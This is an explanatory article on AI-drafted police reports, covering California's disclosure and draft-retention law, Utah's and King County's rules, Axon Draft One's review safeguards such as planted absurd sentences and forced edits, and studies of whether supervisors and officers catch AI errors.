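California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every police agency in the state to have a policy on AI-written reports. Each of these reports must name the AI program and state, on every page or in the body of the text, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who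 used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

In the car park case, the prosecutor would know from the label that software had written some of the report, but not which part. The first draft would mention the knife. The law does not require a record of the edits made between that draft and the final report. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required the software to log everyone who changed a report, but the final law omits this. The section also sets no penalty and gives courts no instructions for handling a report that lacks the required label.

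It covers systems that draft a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* mentions an immigration agent who used ChatGPT to write reports. A judge said this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police, objected that the label would stigmatise officers' work even where AI had done very little, and that defence lawyers would exploit it. The first objection is plausible, because people often trust somebody less after learning that they used AI. As for the second, the law is partly meant to let defence lawyers use the label. A lawyer who knows about the AI draft can ask whether anybody checked it, and an officer who did has a good answer.

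According to EFF's 2025 review, Utah's law requires AI-assisted reports to carry a disclaimer and a certification that the officer checked them for accuracy. The law has no rule on first drafts like California's. A Utah lawyer would learn that AI had helped with the car park report, but could not tell from the file whether the mention of the knife came from the model or the officer.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and refused all police narratives written with AI assistance. Its memo to police, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, described an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene. An error like that may not affect the case, but the officer who signed off on the report has certified something false, and defence lawyers can raise it whenever that officer testifies.

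Refusing AI-assisted reports avoids the problem of reviewing them, provided that officers comply. But prosecutors still have to know which reports AI helped to write, and experienced police supervisors can't tell by reading them. Without a label or a usage log, prosecutors would depend on officers to admit that they had broken the rule.

California's law may have discouraged some use of AI. According to the law firm Vista Criminal Law, San Diego's police banned the use of AI to draft reports from 23 March 2026, partly because of the new disclosure duty.

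### Planted squirrels and forced edits

Axon offers departments several settings meant to make officers read what they sign. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, and the officer has to delete them before copying or submitting the report. The guide's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a suspect whose fate depends on a game of rock-paper-scissors.

Removing the planted squirrels shows that an officer has looked at the page, which a signature does not. But a reader could spot a squirrel while skimming and still miss the knife, because knives are the sort of thing police reports contain. The Federation of American Scientists similarly says in a memo that planted errors may do little good if they are unlike the ones AI makes, though it adds that this needs testing. Real errors can be subtle. In a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project described in the memo,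 researchers told an AI system that an assault victim had not gone to hospital, and it wrote that the victim had refused to go.

AI sometimes makes absurd errors of its own. In late 2025, a report-writing program used by police in Heber City, Utah, picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog* on a television in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). The police noticed, but that is little reassurance, because the errors a department hears about are mostly the ones that are easy to see.

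Planted errors could do much more if they resembled real ones. Software testers sometimes use the same trick to estimate how many faults they have missed. If planted and real errors are equally easy to find, then

real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose officers find 60 of 100 realistic planted errors, and also correct 30 real ones. The estimate is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50 real errors, so about 20 got through. With squirrels, officers would find all 100, and the formula would give 30 real errors with none left over. That answer would be wrong because the squirrels are so much easier to find. (These numbers are invented.)

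Absurd planted errors, such as a squirrel, are still safer than plausible ones, such as a knife, in case an officer fails to remove them. A squirrel in a report sent to a prosecutor would be embarrassing, but a false mention of a knife could put somebody on trial. According to EFF, Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass the software's safeguards at least three times. The software would be safer if it counted and deleted any planted errors the officer missed. The guide's list of log entries currently includes draft requests, signatures and settings changes, but not the number of planted errors an officer missed on the first attempt.

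Another setting requires the officer to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words. Departments can make this a condition of submitting the report or just a reminder. Changes include deleting words, moving them without altering them, and replacing a placeholder with new text, but removing a squirrel doesn't count.

For a 400-word draft, the lowest threshold is 40 words. An officer could meet it by moving a 40-word paragraph from the end to the beginning without reading it, and could nearly meet it by filling in three placeholders with about a dozen words each. Neither change would remove the knife from the draft.

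Suppose another officer plays the recording, hears the mistake and changes "a knife" to "no knife". This is exactly what the department wants, but it changes only one word, or 0.25% of the draft, and the software would require 39 more changes. The officer must then reword sentences that were already right, which takes time, might introduce an error and makes it harder to see later which words came from the model. Raising the threshold to 40% would require 160 changes and make these problems worse.

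An editing threshold would catch an officer who pastes the draft without editing it, and some officers may read more carefully if they have to make edits. But an officer who thoroughly checks an accurate draft would also leave it unchanged.

Officers can delete the headers and footers before copying the draft. A prosecutor who reads only the report then could not tell that somebody used Draft One, though an administrator could find out from the log. Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents with an arrest, where a mistake could do the most damage, but departments can switch it on for both. If an officer enters a less serious incident type to get past a block, the log records that too.

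Most of these protections work only if a department wants them. According to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), the journalist Tekendra Parmar found from public documents that police departments had turned off tools that show which reports AI wrote.

### What the defence could learn from a retained draft

When California's governor signed the law in 2025, EFF pointed out that Draft One didn't keep the first drafts the law required. Departments could comply if Axon changed the product or officers saved those drafts themselves, or they could stop using Draft One. Axon planned a fix for December 2025, a month before the law took effect. The guide now describes a setting that keeps the AI draft as the officer sees it before inserting it into the report. The saved draft doesn't include any squirrels, headers or footers because the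 software adds them later. Downloaded copies carry a clear notice that they are AI-generated and no officer had edited them.

The setting is off by default because, Axon says, departments should first update their policies and retention schedules. That is fair, but a California department that forgets to turn it on will break the law unless its officers save every first draft themselves. Another option deletes each draft when the department deletes the recording it was based on. If a department keeps recordings for two years and reports for ten, this option would delete the draft eight years too early, and the guide warns such departments not to use it. In Axon's own records system, redacting the narrative as part of a partial seal also deletes the whole draft unless someone downloads it first.

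The table shows what a defence lawyer in the car park case could find out, assuming the department has kept the recording.

| Question | Default settings | California's requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to write the report? | Only from the usage log | Yes, from the label |
| What did the witness say? | Yes, from the recording | Yes, from the recording |
| Did the knife come from the AI draft or the officer's edits? | Only if the officer remembers | Yes, by comparing the draft with the report |
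| Did the draft get the knife from the audio or from the officer's notes? | Partly, from the recording | Partly, from the recording |
| Did the officer change the sentence and then change it back? | No | No |
| Did anyone check the sentence before signing? | No | No |

The recording alone is enough to challenge the claim about the knife, but the draft is needed to work out who made the mistake. If the draft mentions a knife, the officer overlooked an error. If it mentions only keys, the officer added the knife to the signed report, which is far more serious. A retained draft can therefore clear an officer as well as embarrass one. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said prosecutors never want an officer on the stand who says "The AI wrote that, I didn't", according to Fortune (2024). Without the draft, nobody can tell whether an officer who says this is telling the truth.

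California defines the first draft as the text produced solely by AI, but Draft One may have built that text partly from notes the officer typed or dictated. The log shows that the officer added something, but not what. If the recording contains no mention of a knife, the model may have invented the detail or the officer may have typed it in.

Under California law, a draft is also not the officer's statement. So a defence lawyer probably couldn't present the knife in the draft as something the officer once claimed, but could still ask why the knife was in the signed report.

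### Whether officers and supervisors catch the errors

No published study measures whether the label, the planted errors or the forced edits make anyone check a police report more carefully. Nobody seems to have published an audit of compliance with California's law, or reported a case in which a lawyer has used a retained draft. The law is less than a year old, so the lack of court cases is unsurprising. EFF has said it will monitor compliance, but it warns in its guide to requesting these records that California's public records law broadly exempts police material.

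The best evidence on supervisors comes from Adams and colleagues (2026), in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*. They recruited 92 people of sergeant's rank or above, with an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, and collected 354 ratings of 80 real reports. According to an account of the study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes such tools, officers had written 20 of these reports with Draft One. The supervisors didn't know which ones, and they did no better than chance when asked to pick them out.

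They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet they approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time. They also found the AI-assisted reports less complete, but this did not change their decisions either. Less complete reports are to be expected, since the software works from speech and can't mention what nobody said aloud.

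The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence on its own (*p* = 0.038), since accuracy was one of six qualities that the supervisors rated. AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. If the ratings were independent, all six would differ in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time, but they probably weren't independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The accuracy ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, and the knife would have seemed accurate.

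The study shows that supervisors need a label to know that AI was involved, but since no report had one, it can't show what effect a label would have had. A more specific label, such as "Drafted from audio only", might be even more useful because it would give a sergeant a reason to ask what the officer saw or smelled. Similarly, telling code reviewers to look for security problems helped them find some.

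There is less evidence about officers. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists gives no error rates, and notes that this was a university exercise with officers who had no training in editing AI text.

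Some officers do find mistakes. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), Lafayette police complained in emails obtained by Forbes that Form One, a different Axon product, got names and number plates wrong. One officer said that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Such complaints cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

A randomised trial of Draft One found that it did not reduce the time officers spent on reports. The California committee's analysis suggests this may be because a draft still needs careful review and editing. If officers did spend the time that way, it would be a mildly encouraging sign that they scrutinise the drafts, but they could equally have spent it filling in placeholders and rearranging paragraphs.

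Departments already hold some of the data they would need to study how carefully officers review drafts. Draft One's logs record when an officer requests a draft and when the officer signs it, and the wider system logs when someone opens a recording. An officer who signs a 500-word draft 40 seconds after requesting it has not read it properly. A longer gap proves little, since the officer may have been doing something else, and someone who opens a recording may not listen to it. To learn how many errors remain in signed reports, a department would have to check a random sample against the recordings.
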